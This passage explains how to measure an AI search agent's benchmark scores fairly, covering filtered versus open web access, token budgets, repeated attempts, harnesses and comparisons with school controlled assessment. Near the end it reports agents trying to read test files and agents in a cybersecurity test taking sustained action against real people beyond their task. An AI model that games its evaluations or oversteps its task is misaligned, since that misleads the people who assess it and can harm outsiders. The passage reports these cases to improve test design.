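gain from the filtered web = 52 − 24 = 28 points

further gain from removing the filter = 58 − 52 = 6 points

total gain from the open web = 28 + 6 = 34 points

The agent scores eight points higher with the fixed collection than with the filtered web, perhaps because the collection is certain to contain the evidence, while the live web may not. The two conditions may also use different search engines. The six-point gain from removing the filter may come from copied answers, but some of it could come from useful pages on the blocked sites. Testers could find out by reading the transcripts for the questions whose results changed.

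A net gain can also hide losses. The filtered web added 56 correct answers overall, but it might have corrected 64 wrong answers and made eight right ones wrong. Encarnación and colleagues even found that turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

They also asked each question three times under the same conditions, and the model changed its answer on up to 21% of the questions. Small gains therefore need caution. If removing the filter corrected 18 answers but made six others wrong, the gain would be six points, with a 95% confidence interval from about one point to 11. Repeating every run several times would reduce the uncertainty from the model's inconsistency, and adding questions would reduce the rest.

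Which score to use depends on what the testers want to know.

| What the testers want to know | Score to use |
|---|---|
| How much the model can answer from memory | No tools (24%) |
| Which of two models is better at finding and using evidence | Fixed collection (60%), alongside each model's score without tools |
| What a user could get from the agent on a similar question with no published answer | Filtered web (52%) |
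| What a user could get on these particular questions, copied answers included | Open web (58%) |

The filtered and open web scores apply to a user who types in a question and accepts the answer. Someone who spots mistakes and asks follow-up questions might do better, and someone who talks the agent out of a correct answer would do worse. To measure that, researchers need to compare people working with and without the system. The improvement AI makes to people's performance is called uplift, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on draft guidance for measuring it until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for superintelligence.)

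### Time, computing budget and attempts

The four scores are comparable only if the agent has the same limits in each condition. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the limit on computing, counted in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Six models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) without tools, and raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to five million increased their scores by about 12 percentage points on average. If testers allowed the higher limit only when the agent had web access, they could mistake a gain of that size for the effect of search.

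The effect varied widely between benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that people already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten times the usual budget added about 12 points, but that result comes from only 12 of its problems.

Extra attempts can help even more. Letting the models submit further answers on HLE raised their scores by 9.3 points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when they were told after each submission whether it was right. Few users could give such feedback, because a user who knew the answer would not need to ask. The smaller gain also overstates the benefit to a user, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, and a user would not know which one to believe.

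Equal token limits can still favour one condition. An agent that reads web pages uses tokens on them, while an agent without tools can use its whole budget for reasoning. With a small budget, search might appear useless only because the agent ran out of tokens before it could use what it found. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same ones. They also found that newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so a single low limit can hide progress between generations. In the invented example, testers could run all four conditions at 100,000 tokens and again at two million, and calculate the gains separately for each limit.

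### Objections to the comparison with schools

No test of a model is wholly unaided, because some software, called a harness, must give the model instructions and collect its answer. "Unaided" GCSE work also allowed some help, within stated limits. Testers can still choose a simple harness as the baseline, describe it fully and measure what each addition contributes.

The objection still has some force, because the choice of baseline can change the ranking. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI testing bodies, lists harness design among the additional problems in testing agents. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B 46% in a shared harness, but A scores 52% and B 58% in harnesses designed for them. The shared harness gives a fairer comparison under one set of conditions, but the second pair of scores is more useful to a buyer who would get each model with its own harness,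 provided both developers had similar time and money for the design. Testers could publish both pairs of scores.

Another objection is that supervision does not prevent the use of answers learned beforehand, such as a memorised French essay or a benchmark answer from a model's training. The remedy is to set tasks that the student or model has not seen. GCSE language exams now do this with unseen questions, and AI evaluations can do it with private or newly written benchmarks.

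New questions work less well for AI than for schools, though. An exam board can set a new paper every summer and adjust the grade boundaries, but AI testers often want to compare this year's model with last year's on identical tasks, and the older model may no longer be available to take a new test. A test without tools should also measure some of what a model remembers, such as the boiling point of ethanol, even if that fact appears in a benchmark. Testers can at least compare scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty, because a much lower score on the new ones would suggest that the model had memorised some of the old answers.

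Removing tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, because using them is often the skill of interest. This is a good argument against testing only without tools, but controlled assessment did not require that. It left room for fieldwork and research, and an AI tester can likewise leave the search engine available and block only the copied answers.

Testers would gain less from also copying the schools' timetable, by letting an agent research freely and then having it answer from its notes without web access. Schools needed a supervised stage because teachers could not see what pupils did at home, whereas a good transcript already records an agent's research. Disconnecting the agent also would not remove an answer it had copied into its notes.

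AI testers can standardise conditions more easily than schools could. They can give a thousand runs identical files, tools and time limits, while two teachers could read the same rule about notes and enforce it differently. But a mistake in a test environment is present in every run, whereas a lenient teacher affected only one school's marks, and a model that finds the mistake once may find it again. Some agents also look for such mistakes persistently, as the attempts to read test files in Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment show.

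An agent that goes beyond its task can also do harm outside the test. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and with monitoring while the agents work. If the new controls block sites that agents had used legitimately, a model could score lower than it would have under the old ones without being any less capable.
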